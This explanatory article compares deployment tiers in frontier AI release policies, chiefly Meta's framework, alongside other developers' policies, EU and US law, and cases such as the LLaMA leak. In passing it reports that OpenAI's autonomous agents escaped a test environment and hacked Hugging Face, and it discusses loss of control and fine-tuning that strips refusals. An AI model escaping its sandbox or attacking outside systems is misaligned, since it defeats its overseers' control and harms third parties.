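# Deployment tiers in frontier AI release policies

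## What a deployment tier is

A deployment tier is a class of access to an artificial intelligence model, defined by who may use the model and who holds a copy of it. Developers of frontier models, the most capable models, can let only their own staff use a model, give it to a few outside partners, try it on a small share of their customers, offer it to everyone as an online service, or publish it for download. They keep a different amount of control in each case, so they attach different tests and safeguards to each tier.

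### Weights, APIs, fine-tuning and frameworks

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, or parameters, which software adjusts repeatedly during training until the model predicts its training material well. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). At one byte per weight, they take up about 816 gigabytes, and Meta reports that two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each can hold the whole model. Anyone who has the weights and a big enough machine can run the model without asking permission.

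Most users never handle a model's weights. They type into an app, or they write a program that reaches the model through an API (application programming interface). The program sends a request over the internet to a server, which runs the model and sends back the answer. The weights stay on the server, and whoever operates it can inspect each request. The operator is usually the model's developer, but firms such as Baseten, Groq and Together AI sell API access to Muse Spark Open, so customers can't tell whether a model's weights are public just because it has an API.

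Fine-tuning is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour or skills. A law firm might fine-tune a general model on its own contracts so that the model drafts in the firm's style. Fine-tuning needs far less computing power than the original training, and it can also remove behaviour the developer added on purpose, such as refusing to help with weapons.

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests and safeguards its most capable models. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the source of the five tiers below, covers catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, which means that people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system and cannot feasibly regain that ability. The framework applies to a model if Meta expects it to match or exceed certain earlier models in those areas, or if its training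 took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. Meta records the model's planned tier early, along with its expected capabilities and intended uses, because the plan affects which tests Meta runs before release.

### Meta's five tiers

Meta's first framework, the Frontier AI Framework, is dated 3 February 2025. Meta renamed it in version 2, dated 7 April 2026, and Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* presented that version to the public the next day. Meta was still applying this framework on 9 July, the date of its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026).

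Version 2 may since have been replaced. On 15 October 2026 Meta wrote that it had evaluated Muse Spark Open under a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". The announcement gives no version number for that framework, does not explain how it relates to version 2, and does not mention the tiers. Meta has renamed its policy once before, so the new framework is probably version 2's successor. It is unclear whether it keeps the five tiers, and version 2 is the latest text known to contain them.

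In an appendix to that version, Meta defines five forms of deployment:

- Internal deployment: only Meta personnel can use the model. A programmer at the company asks an unreleased model to find the fault in a piece of code.
- Limited deployment: Meta releases a final version to a limited set of outside parties that it has vetted and considers trustworthy. A security firm signs an agreement and tries the finished model on its own network.
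- Controlled deployment: a small, percentage-limited set of product users gets the model before it becomes broadly available. Two friends open the same chat app on the same afternoon, and one of them gets answers from the new model without having asked for it.
- Closed release: Meta releases the model widely in its products but does not make it directly available to external partners with open weights. Someone planning dinner asks the assistant in a messaging app for a recipe.
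- Open release: Meta releases the weights for open research or development, either straight from the main round of training or after fine-tuning. A student downloads them and runs the model on a university computer with no internet connection.

Meta made one of each kind of wide release within one week of October 2026. Its new flagship, Muse Wonder, is a "closed" model whose best versions Meta sells directly to businesses, according to The Irish Times' *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta has reached AI ‘frontier’* (2026). Three days later, Meta released Muse Spark Open openly.

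The names "limited" and "controlled" are easy to confuse. A limited deployment is open only to participants the company has vetted, whereas a controlled deployment includes a percentage of ordinary users, for instance in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on different groups. A limited deployment might involve a dozen organisations, while a controlled deployment to one per cent of a service with a billion users would reach ten million people. The five tiers therefore do not form a series in which each reaches a few more people than the last.

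Only the definitions of closed and open release mention weights, so a partner in a limited deployment might receive the weights or only a login. Meta notes that industry and regulators have not agreed on some of these terms and that it may revise them. Other developers and several laws set the boundaries between tiers differently.

### Tier and risk threshold

A deployment tier specifies who gets access to a model. Under its framework, Meta also assigns models a separate risk threshold of "moderate or lower", "high" or "critical", according to how much they could contribute to a catastrophe. Meta bases the threshold on tests that it typically runs before adding safeguards. A "controlled" deployment is not one meant for "critical" models, but readers confuse tiers and thresholds partly because the words sound alike.

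A model with a "high" risk rating can still be released to the public. Meta found that Muse Spark 1.1 reached the high threshold before safeguards, though it stayed at moderate or lower in the loss-of-control domain. The company then added several layers of safeguards, judged that the residual risk (what remains once safeguards are in place) had fallen to moderate or lower in every domain, and released the model. A company may also keep a fairly harmless model to itself because it is unfinished or too expensive to run.

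Meta's earlier policy probably contributed to the confusion. In the February 2025 version, the instruction was "Do not release" at the high threshold and "Stop" at the critical threshold, so the danger rating was very nearly a release decision. According to the change log of version 2, Meta replaced these instructions with "Deploy with mitigations" and "Develop with Mitigations". Meta can now go ahead at every level once it has shown that safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

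The scales are still linked in one respect, because part of Meta's test for the critical threshold is whether the company can mitigate a risk "in the proposed deployment context". A safeguard that works on Meta's servers may be useless on someone else's computer, so the same model could pass the test as a closed release but fail it as an open one.

### Why the safeguards differ

A developer's ability to address misuse depends on whether it can monitor use, whether users can modify the model, and whether it can withdraw the access it has given.

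Suppose someone wants help breaking into a company's network. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can screen the request automatically, record it and compare it with other requests from the same account. It can monitor its own employees in the same way if it has set up logging. If the person runs Muse Spark Open on two desktop computers at home, Meta can't see the request. A hosting firm can monitor customers on its own servers, but a determined attacker can avoid using a hosting firm.

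Modification matters because some safeguards are part of the weights. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a person who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing. Honest users want the same training tools for their own work. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes support for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on worked examples, and for reinforcement learning, which trains it by rewarding good results. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because its weights would be public, and reports strong safeguards in the categories of risk that it measured. However, testing the published model cannot establish how an altered copy will behave. Customers of a closed release can try to trick the model with clever wording but cannot change its weights directly. If the developer offers fine-tuning through an API, the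 customer's modified copy stays on the developer's servers, and the developer can inspect both the training examples and the result.

When its other precautions fail, a developer may try to withdraw the model. After a closed release, it can suspend an account, tighten a filter or take the whole model offline within hours. The weights of Muse Spark Open, however, are available from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Meta could ask all four to remove them, but copies already downloaded would still work. Meta's licence sets commercial terms that give the company a legal claim against violators it can identify, but no technical way to stop the others.

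All three properties favour the developer in Meta's controlled deployment and closed release, because people use a product that the developer runs. In an open release, the developer loses all three. In a limited deployment, the result depends on whether the partner receives the weights. Meta therefore treats a change from closed to open as a reason to update a model's preparedness report, its published account of risk tests, safeguards and the release decision. It promises such a report for every closed or open release of a frontier model. Before a controlled deployment, it promises a preliminary assessment if the model is likely to be more capable in the dangerous areas than its predecessors. It covers internal use in a separate risk report.

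Restricting outside access addresses only some of the risks. Meta judges that catastrophes involving cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons are more likely to come from hostile users of closed or open-weight models, while loss of control may be about equally likely in any type of deployment, including internal use. A model can act against its developer's wishes without any prompting from the public. Keeping models inside the company would not have prevented what happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an episode The Irish Times mentions in its account of Meta's launch.

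Publishing a model's weights can also improve safety, because outside researchers can then examine the model without the developer's permission. Meta counts this independent inspection among the benefits of publishing. However, inspection does not let the developer withdraw a model after publishing the weights.

### From GPT-2 to a gradient of release

Developers reached these distinctions through particular release decisions, two of them at OpenAI. In February 2019 the company announced GPT-2, a text-writing model with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. Meanwhile, OpenAI shared the larger versions with selected research partners, which in Meta's vocabulary would be a limited deployment ahead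 of an open release. In August two computer scientists from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a replication of the full-sized model, which made the delay less useful than the company might have hoped.

In June 2020, OpenAI offered access to GPT-3 through an API, at first to a restricted group of customers, and kept the weights private. It argued that an API made it easier to respond to misuse because it could adjust access later, which it could not do with a published model. It also had commercial reasons. Selling access would pay for research, and few outsiders had the equipment to run so large a model. Safety and commercial reasons both favored an API, so it is hard to judge how much each influenced the decision.

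Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) turned this practice into a general proposal. Under structured access, a developer lets people interact with an AI system at arm's length instead of handing it over. The developer has to restrict what users can do and prevent them from modifying or reverse-engineering the system to get round those restrictions. Because of the second requirement, the proposal favours models that run on the developer's servers.

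Irene Solaiman, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, objected to treating release as a choice between open and closed, and set out six levels in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The more closed levels give the developer more control over risk but let fewer people audit the model. Her levels correspond only roughly to Meta's tiers.

| Solaiman's level | Nearest tier in Meta's framework | Where they differ |
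|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Internal deployment | Close match |
| Gradual or staged release | Limited or controlled deployment | GPT-2's stages were model sizes; Meta's controlled deployment restricts the share of users |
| Hosted access | Closed release | Close match |
| Access through an API | Closed release | Meta's definition mentions its products and does not name APIs |
| Downloadable | Open release | Close match |
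| Fully open | Open release | Meta's definition requires the weights, not the training data or code |

Solaiman's scale makes finer distinctions among open releases. Muse Spark Open would count as downloadable because its weights are available under a licence with commercial terms, and a project that also published its data and training code would rank a level higher. Meta's list makes finer distinctions among restricted forms of access, separating vetted partners from a random sample of the public. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also has a table of access levels. It resembles Solaiman's scale more than Meta's list because it orders models by how much of them outsiders can reach. The size of the audience matters little in such an ordering. A chatbot open to one per cent of a company's users gives each of them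 the same access as if it were open to all, but Meta would class the first case as a controlled deployment and the second as a closed release.

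## How developers and laws define the tiers

Meta's list of tiers is unusual because other developers mostly sort their models by how dangerous they are, and consider access only where it changes which safeguards a model needs. Lawmakers had to define when a company's duties begin, and mostly chose the moment a model reaches someone outside the company. A small trial can therefore be a deployment under a company's own policy, a market launch under European law, and arguably not a deployment under Californian law.

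### Eight frameworks compared

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, collected the frameworks of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve developers commit to safeguards for deployed models, and nine set conditions for halting a deployment. Eight also set conditions for halting development, which can apply before anyone outside the company has used the model.

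METR's comparison dates from December 2025, but the table uses the newer policy versions that Meta and Google issued in April 2026. Anthropic's row shows how the company defined its tiers in 2025, under version 2.2 of its policy. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026, so the row may not match what it does now.

| Framework | How the developer grades danger | Forms of access it distinguishes | Use inside the company |
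|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, version 2 (April 2026) | Moderate or lower, high, critical | Internal, limited, controlled, closed, open | Counts as deployment |
| Google, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Tracked and critical capability levels | External, internal and "high-risk internal" deployment; trusted testers; open weights | Counts as deployment, but needs deployment safeguards only in some cases |
| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | High, critical | External release, agents for staff only, fine-tuning access, open weights | Covered for important agents, and for every model at the critical level |
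| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025, since replaced) | Capability thresholds, each with required safeguards | Customers, employees | Covered by the deployment standard |
| Microsoft (2025) | Low, medium, high, critical | Phased release, trusted users | Conditions for halting development |
| Amazon (2025) | Critical capability thresholds | Deployment as a whole | No conditions for halting development |
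| xAI (2025) | Numerical thresholds on tests | Trusted parties, consumers, business customers | No conditions for halting development |
| G42 (2025) | Capability thresholds | Deployment as a whole | Conditions for halting development |

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to Meta's list, but it spreads the distinctions across its rules instead of defining them in one place. It mainly distinguishes external from internal deployment. Google tests a new frontier model against its danger levels before the first external deployment. It may skip that assessment for a low-risk external deployment, such as one to a small number of trusted testers, if Google's responsible body accepts the remaining risk. This exception can apply even to a model that has already reached a danger level. Meta would probably call such a release a limited deployment.

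Whether Google requires deployment safeguards for internal use depends on the kind of danger. If a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network, Google requires them only when it gives outsiders access. If the model could do much of the work of AI research itself, Google also requires them for "high-risk internal deployment". Google explains that different kinds of deployment could lead to severe harm in the two cases. Outsiders need access to a model to misuse it, but a model that helps build its own successor can cause harm even if it is used only inside the company.

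Google's rules on open models appear in its framework's passages on security. Google matches the protection of a model's weights against theft to the danger the model poses, and it lists several grounds on which it may accept less protection. One is a judgement that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. This makes sense, because there is little point in protecting weights from theft if anyone can download them.

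OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels. In the passages that METR quotes, a model at the "high" level needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a model at the "critical" level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI plans to keep it in-house. The framework also covers important agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that only OpenAI's staff use. Meta has a separate tier for published weights, whereas OpenAI treats publishing weights, like letting customers fine-tune a model, as a change in the conditions of use that may require a new assessment.

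Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy paired each capability threshold with required safeguards. Its deployment standard was meant to keep use safe for employees as well as customers, so on this point Anthropic used "deployment" as broadly as Meta did.

Microsoft's framework includes phased release and access for trusted users among the safeguards the company may apply to a risky model, so a team that finds a worrying capability could respond by choosing a narrower release. Meta, by contrast, normally starts from the planned tier and picks safeguards to suit it. Its cybersecurity section is an exception: if a model becomes very good at finding software flaws, Meta will consider giving defenders, such as large software companies, access on different terms.

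xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, distinguishes between kinds of customer. It may reserve the full functions of a system for trusted parties, partners and government agencies, and may set different controls for consumers on a phone app and businesses that use an API. Those consumers and businesses would both normally belong to a closed release in Meta's list. Amazon and the Abu Dhabi technology group G42 attach safeguards to what a model can do: once it crosses a capability threshold, it needs more protection.

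### Words with more than one meaning

Even within Meta's framework, "deployment" has more than one meaning. The glossary counts use by Meta's own staff as deployment, but the rules on chemical and biological weapons list "internal usage" among the ways a model could contribute to harm before full deployment. The difference affects the rule that Meta may deploy a high-risk model only with safeguards. Under the glossary's definition, that rule would apply even when a Meta programmer tries out a new model. The weapons rules suggest a narrower reading, because there Meta promises only that it will not deploy such a model "externally" without strong evidence that the safeguards hold. Both readings cover a limited deployment to vetted partners, since those partners are external.

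Meta appears to use "controlled" in two senses. Version 2 uses the word for a percentage-limited trial. In the blog post presenting that version, Meta wrote that its standards apply to frontier deployments "whether they're open, controlled API access, or closed models". There, "controlled" appears to mean that customers reach the model through an API that Meta runs, on terms Meta can set. The phrase doesn't imply a cap on the number of users.

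The blog post also separates controlled API access from closed models, while version 2 groups them. When Meta describes in version 2 how it tests safeguards for closed deployments, it imagines attackers with "API-level access". An API open to every business that signs up would therefore count as controlled under the blog post but closed under version 2. The same question arises with Meta's latest flagship. *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) announced immediate access through the Meta Model API and a coding product, with access through the Muse assistant to follow soon afterwards, starting with paying subscribers. Unless Meta also caps the subscribers' share, this early access is not the percentage trial that version 2 describes.

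A reader who confuses the two senses and takes "controlled API access" to mean a controlled deployment will also misunderstand Meta's duties. They would expect a preliminary assessment at most, but Meta has promised a public report for a closed release.

Newspapers use "controlled" and "limits" more loosely. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development* has a headline in which Meta calls for a "controlled approach" and OpenAI for "limits", but the article is about the pace of research, not controlled or limited deployment. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that companies agree on capability levels they would not cross until they understood their models better.

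The meaning of "critical" also varies by company. At Meta and OpenAI, it is the top level, above "high", and can require safeguards while a model is still in development. Google calls its main set of danger levels "critical capability levels", and Amazon has "critical capability thresholds". A model that Google says has reached a critical level may be no more dangerous than one that Meta rates "high".

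Regulators use the word "tier" differently. In both the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's law, a tier is a level of danger, which Meta would call a risk threshold. A measure of the EU code, quoted by METR, requires signatories to define "systemic risk tiers" based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. California's law allows for "multiple-tiered thresholds".

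### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act defines a "deployer" as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority in professional work, such as a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool. A model developer's duties begin when the developer places the model on the market. Under Article 3, this means making the model available in the EU for the first time, by supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anybody pays.

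Both a free download and access through a login can meet the Act's definition of placing a model on the market. The preamble lists software libraries, APIs, direct downloads and physical copies as ways of doing this. The definition sets no minimum number of users, so a limited deployment to one vetted partner under a commercial contract could bring the legal duties of a wide release.

The EU AI Act probably also applies to a controlled deployment in Europe. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but under Article 2 this exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An A/B test on ordinary users of a chat app would be hard to describe as anything other than real-world testing.

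According to recital 97 of the Act's preamble, the duties should not apply when a developer uses its own model purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, as long as the use does not affect people's rights. A company that lets its engineers tidy up old code with an unreleased model would probably meet both conditions. If the same model sorted job applications, it would affect the applicants' rights. If it answered customers' complaints, it could be essential to a service. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but are not binding in the way its articles are, so a company that relies on this one takes some legal risk.

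The Act's exemption for open-source models is of limited use to frontier developers. Under Article 53, a developer that publishes a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence need not prepare the technical documentation that other developers must prepare for regulators and for companies building on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. The exemption does not apply if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10^25 operations. The computing threshold in Meta's definition of a frontier model is ten times higher, so a model that met it would lose the exemption unless its developer could overturn the presumption.

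The licence may also be an obstacle. In guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission said that a licence is not free and open-source if, for example, it limits use to research or requires a separate commercial licence for certain uses. Muse Spark Open comes with commercial terms, so it may not count as open-source under the Act even if Meta calls it open.

These rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. For models that were on the market before the rules began to apply, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

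### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Employees are not third parties in the ordinary sense, so the definition excludes what Meta calls internal deployment.

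The definition excludes giving a model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it. This exception clearly fits a laboratory hired to look for dangerous capabilities. It does not fit a bank that has early access because it wants to use the model, even though Meta might class both as partners in a limited deployment. The wording is less clear about controlled deployments. A company could argue that it runs an A/B test mainly to evaluate the new model. But the users have a working product and are there to use it, so treating the test as deployment seems the better reading of "make available".

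SB 53's definition of "deploy" leaves out use by a developer's own staff, but the law covers that use through separate duties. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also describe how it reviews its safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or to use it extensively inside the company.

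Under the clause METR quotes, a large developer must also "implement" and "comply with" its framework. A company still chooses much of what it promises, but California can enforce those promises with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The terms used in a voluntary policy therefore have some legal weight. If Meta's framework contains a duty for closed releases, whether a launch was closed or controlled matters legally in California.

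Asianet Newsable reports that California has sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing models without necessary safeguards. The complaint cites, among other things, the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The article does not name the statute behind the suit, so the case is not yet evidence of how a court would interpret SB 53.

New York's RAISE Act originally defined deployment more broadly. In the version the legislature passed in June 2025, to "deploy" meant to use a frontier model or make it foreseeably available to third parties, except for training, development or evaluation. A developer could therefore have deployed a model by using it only internally. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law, so the final definition probably follows California's,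 and the original is not a reliable guide to it. The act imposes no reporting duties on releases in New York until it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### What developers must disclose for each tier

The table compares Meta's promises in version 2 with the main duties under the two laws in force. The California column applies to large developers and the European column to models with systemic risk.

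| Tier | Meta's framework | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | Regular assessments; a summary to authorities "as appropriate" | Regular summaries of internal-use risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services | No duties from purely internal use that meets both conditions in the preamble |
| Limited | No report of its own | Public report by the time of access, unless the partner mainly develops or evaluates the model | Probably the same duties as a closed release, if the supply is commercial |
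| Controlled | Preliminary assessment if the model is likely to be more capable in dangerous areas; findings published later | Probably a public report by the start of the trial | Probably the same duties as a closed release |
| Closed | Public preparedness report | Public report by the time of release | Technical documentation for regulators and for companies building on the model; public summary of training material; reports of serious incidents |
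| Open | Public preparedness report | Public report by the time of release | Same duties as a closed release; no open-source exemption |

Meta promises that its preparedness reports for closed and open releases will cover how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, how much access they had, and how the model compares with similar ones. Meta may remove trade secrets but will explain such cuts as far as it safely can. A new version needs a report mainly when it is trained from scratch, when an update uses much more computing power or crosses a risk threshold, or when a change such as new tools makes an existing model materially more capable in a dangerous area.

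These reports can give the public unflattering information about the developer. In Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), for instance, a follow-up analysis found "evidence of behavioral impact" in 3 of 20 evaluations. Meta added that none of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or decisions about the launch. Version 2 requires Meta to disclose known problems that could make its safety tests poor predictors of real-world behaviour.

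Meta's scheme has a gap at limited deployment, for which the company has not promised a report, a preliminary assessment or a summary for the authorities. If the model later goes on general release, the preparedness report must include evidence of risks from earlier deployments, which should include whatever the partners discovered. If Meta never releases the model more widely, the framework does not require it to publish anything about those partners' experience. Meta does promise to publish a "model spec" for each of its frontier models, but this describes how Meta wants the model to behave and would not cover what happened on a partner's network.

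SB 53 partly closes this gap. A developer must publish a report before or at the same time as it deploys a new frontier model, even if only one customer gets it. A large developer must include summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The rule exempts only releases to partners who mainly develop or evaluate the model.

For controlled deployments, Meta's policy and California's law differ mainly in when the public gets a report. If Meta's preliminary assessment shows materially higher risk than earlier ones did, the company has to add safeguards before the trial. Meta describes the assessment publicly only in its report on the eventual closed or open release. If California treats the trial as a deployment, the public should have a report on the trial's first day.

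Summaries of the risks from internal use go to government authorities. Meta will "regularly" assess the catastrophic risks and give the relevant authorities a summary as appropriate, with faster updates if dangerous capabilities rise unusually quickly. SB 53 requires large developers to send a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they have reported to the state. Neither rule entitles the public to read the summaries, so people who want to know how a company uses its unreleased models have to rely on what it chooses to publish or on what appears in a later preparedness report.

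European disclosure also goes mostly to officials. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the computing threshold for systemic risk, or after learning that it will. It must also keep technical documentation ready for the Commission's AI Office and report serious incidents. The code of practice requires signatories to send the AI Office a detailed safety report before putting a model on the market, but signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in July 2025. The Act requires a public summary of the training material, but readers can learn little from it about how dangerous the model is.

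Meta's October launch shows how the rules on timing work together. In its announcement, *Muse Wonder* (12 October 2026), Meta promised that a full report with additional safety evaluations would be available "soon". Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026), published the next day, describes a model card, a shorter document about the model and its tests. In the card, Meta could not rule out that Muse Wonder reached the high threshold for chemical and biological misuse before safeguards were applied, and it judged the remaining risk moderate or lower in all three areas of danger.

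Under version 2, Meta must provide a preparedness report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", which does not clearly mean on the same day. California's SB 53 requires the risk summaries to be public by the time of deployment, but a developer may put them in a model card. Meta can therefore meet that deadline with a model card and provide the longer report later, as long as the card contains everything the law requires.

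Meta released Muse Wonder under its Superintelligence Scaling Framework, which probably succeeds version 2, so the wording of the promise about preparedness reports may have changed. Under SB 53, a large developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new text and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

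## Choosing the tier when weights or access are shared

Meta's five definitions are easy to apply to a model that stays on Meta's servers or to one that anybody can download. They are harder to apply when a developer gives up some control, for instance by giving a customer a copy of the weights under contract. The developer still has to choose a tier, because the tests and safeguards it uses depend on the tier.

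### Four questions

The procedure below is a working rule inferred from the frameworks, and no developer has adopted it as written. A developer answers four questions for each version of a model and each way people can access it.

1. Who can use the model? If only the developer's staff can, the answer points to internal deployment. Vetted outsiders point to limited deployment, a capped share of ordinary users to controlled deployment, and anyone who signs up to a closed or open release.
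2. Who holds a copy of the weights? If the developer has the only copies, every tier except open release is still possible. A copy in an outsider's hands points towards open release, even if the outsider has signed a contract.
3. Who can modify the model? If outsiders can retrain it where the developer can't see them, the answer is again open release. A fine-tuning API falls in between, since the developer can inspect what customers do with it.
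4. Can the developer withdraw access? If it can switch the model off by itself, the answer points to closed release or something narrower. If it needs the other side's cooperation, it should assume that it can't.

When the answers point to different tiers, the developer plans for the least restrictive one, where it keeps the least control. It runs the tests and builds the safeguards that suit that tier. From least to most restrictive, the tiers are open release, closed release, controlled deployment, limited deployment and internal use. The developer can still use the accurate name in public, so it may call a deployment limited while its tests and safeguards are those for an open release.

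For Muse Wonder on Meta's API, all four answers are closed release. Any paying developer can use the model, Meta keeps the weights, customers can't retrain the model (as long as Meta offers no fine-tuning), and Meta can close an account. If Meta gave one bank the weights to run in the bank's own data centre, the first answer would be limited deployment and the other three would be open release, so Meta would plan for an open release.

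### The case for the rule and against it

The rule extends something Meta already does. When Meta tests a model's safeguards, it considers attackers who retrain the model, both when the weights are public and when it offers a fine-tuning API. These deployments belong to different tiers, but Meta chooses its tests based on the fact that users can alter the model in both. A developer also risks less by planning for an open release. If the weights never leak, it has spent money and some weeks on extra testing, but if it plans for a limited deployment and then loses the weights, it can't get them back.

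The main objection to the rule is that it can block useful sharing. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, counts independent research among the benefits of open weights. Some of that research, such as tracing which internal calculations lead a model to give a false answer, can't be done through an API. Under the rule, a developer could not give the weights to twenty researchers unless the model was safe enough to give to everyone. Meta also sees benefits in letting trusted scientists use a model's chemical and biological abilities with fewer safeguards. It could still offer them a login, but the rule would make it nearly impossible to give them the weights of that version.

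The rule is also stricter than Meta's text. Meta wants safeguards to withstand attacks that are realistic for the planned deployment. If it does not intend to publish a model, it takes into account that fewer people can access the model and that security measures protect it. The rule makes no allowance for either. This could discourage caution, because a developer that must meet the standard for open release as soon as it shares one copy gains little by guarding that copy well.

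These objections matter most for dangerous models. Meta considers a model at the "moderate or lower" threshold safe for broad deployment without specific safeguards against the catastrophes in its framework, so planning for open release adds little work for such a model. For a model at the "high" threshold, it seems reasonable to keep the rule as a default and let the developer make a written exception if it can point to a technical barrier against copying. A signed promise alone should not be enough, because people who were trusted with the weights appear to have caused both leaks described below.

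### Weights on a cloud company's machines

Anthropic sells its Claude models directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Customers of either cloud service use an ordinary API, but the weights are on the cloud company's machines, so a strict reading of the second question would classify this as an open release.

Deploying a model from a rented data centre is still a closed release. A strict reading would exclude it, which is plainly wrong, because many AI developers rent their data centres and hardly any could then make a closed release. Customers of a cloud service can't download the weights or retrain them unseen, and the developer can end the arrangement. The cloud company holds a copy of the weights, but it can encrypt them, limit access to a few staff and log what those staff do. Technical barriers of this kind justify an exception to the strict reading.

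The exception depends on the host's security. For the frontier models it releases, Meta promises a baseline of controls against theft and tampering by insiders and outsiders. If a host had weaker controls than Meta, a thief would target the host instead. The developer should therefore examine the host's security as closely as its own. Outside observers can rarely check whether it has, because most contracts between developers and cloud companies are private.

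A cloud company may also host a model whose weights are already public. Muse Spark Open is available through the APIs of at least seven firms, including Fireworks AI, Modal and Nebius, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026). Some of them need Meta's permission. If a business and its affiliates took in more than $20 million over the previous twelve months, the licence requires it to notify Meta and sign a separate agreement before selling API access, as Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* explains.

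The agreement gives Meta some say over large hosts, but the tier is still open release, however a customer reaches the model. Anyone can download the same weights elsewhere, and a host below the revenue limit needs no agreement, so Meta may not know it exists.

### Weights on a customer's or government's machines

Banks, hospitals and armies often refuse to send their data to an outside server, and some ask to run the model on their own machines instead. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the US Los Alamos National Laboratory, for nuclear weapons scientists to use.

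An arrangement like this is nominally a limited deployment. The laboratory is a single outside party, and few institutions vet their own staff more thoroughly. The other three answers depend on the laboratory's computer. If its administrators can read the weights, they can copy or retrain them, and the developer can only ask them to stop. Some newer processors can keep a model encrypted even while it runs, so the customer can use the weights but not read them. The developer can reasonably plan a limited deployment if the computer has such hardware, but otherwise the rule is to plan an open release.

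Cutting the machine off from the internet stops the developer from monitoring requests, sending a corrected version or switching the model off. The developer then has to rely on the customer to notice when its own staff misuse the model. But isolation also prevents theft of the weights over the network, so a thief would have to carry a disk out past the guards. Outsiders would probably find it harder to misuse an isolated deployment than an ordinary API.

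Customer changes to a model raise a similar problem. Meta presumes that a model with minor modifications, such as light fine-tuning or an added tool, keeps the original's risk threshold and needs safeguards at least as strong. Meta can enforce this on its own servers, but if a hospital fine-tunes its private copy on patient records and accidentally weakens the model's refusals, Meta might never find out.

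If a developer sold private copies to five hundred companies, the customers would be too many to count as a "limited set". Meta reserves closed release for models it doesn't give partners "with open weights", and it is unclear whether a confidential copy counts as that. An open release is for open research or development, which a confidential copy is not. None of the five definitions fits, so the developer might conclude that it does not have to publish a report. Under the rule, it would prepare for an open release, because one careless customer could make the weights public.

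### Approved researchers and the LLaMA leak

When Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, it offered the weights only to researchers it approved. LLaMA was a family of four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Researchers at universities, public bodies, civil society groups and industrial laboratories could apply, and Meta decided case by case. The licence allowed only non-commercial research. In the terminology Meta adopted three years later, this was a limited deployment in which the partners held the weights.

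Meta's policy of sharing the weights only with approved researchers held for a week. On 3 March someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link led to a torrent, which lets people download pieces of a file from one another, so Meta could not remove the file by having one server taken down. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted or linked to copies, and said it would continue sharing the models with approved researchers.

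Other people quickly built on LLaMA. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, free software that could run the smallest model on a laptop. Three days later, a group at Stanford University presented Alpaca, a version of the same model that it had spent less than $600 training to follow instructions. The Stanford group was the sort of applicant Meta had in mind and did not need the leak, but it published its method and training examples, so anybody with the leaked weights could repeat the work. In June two American senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to criticise the release and ask how Meta had assessed the risks beforehand.

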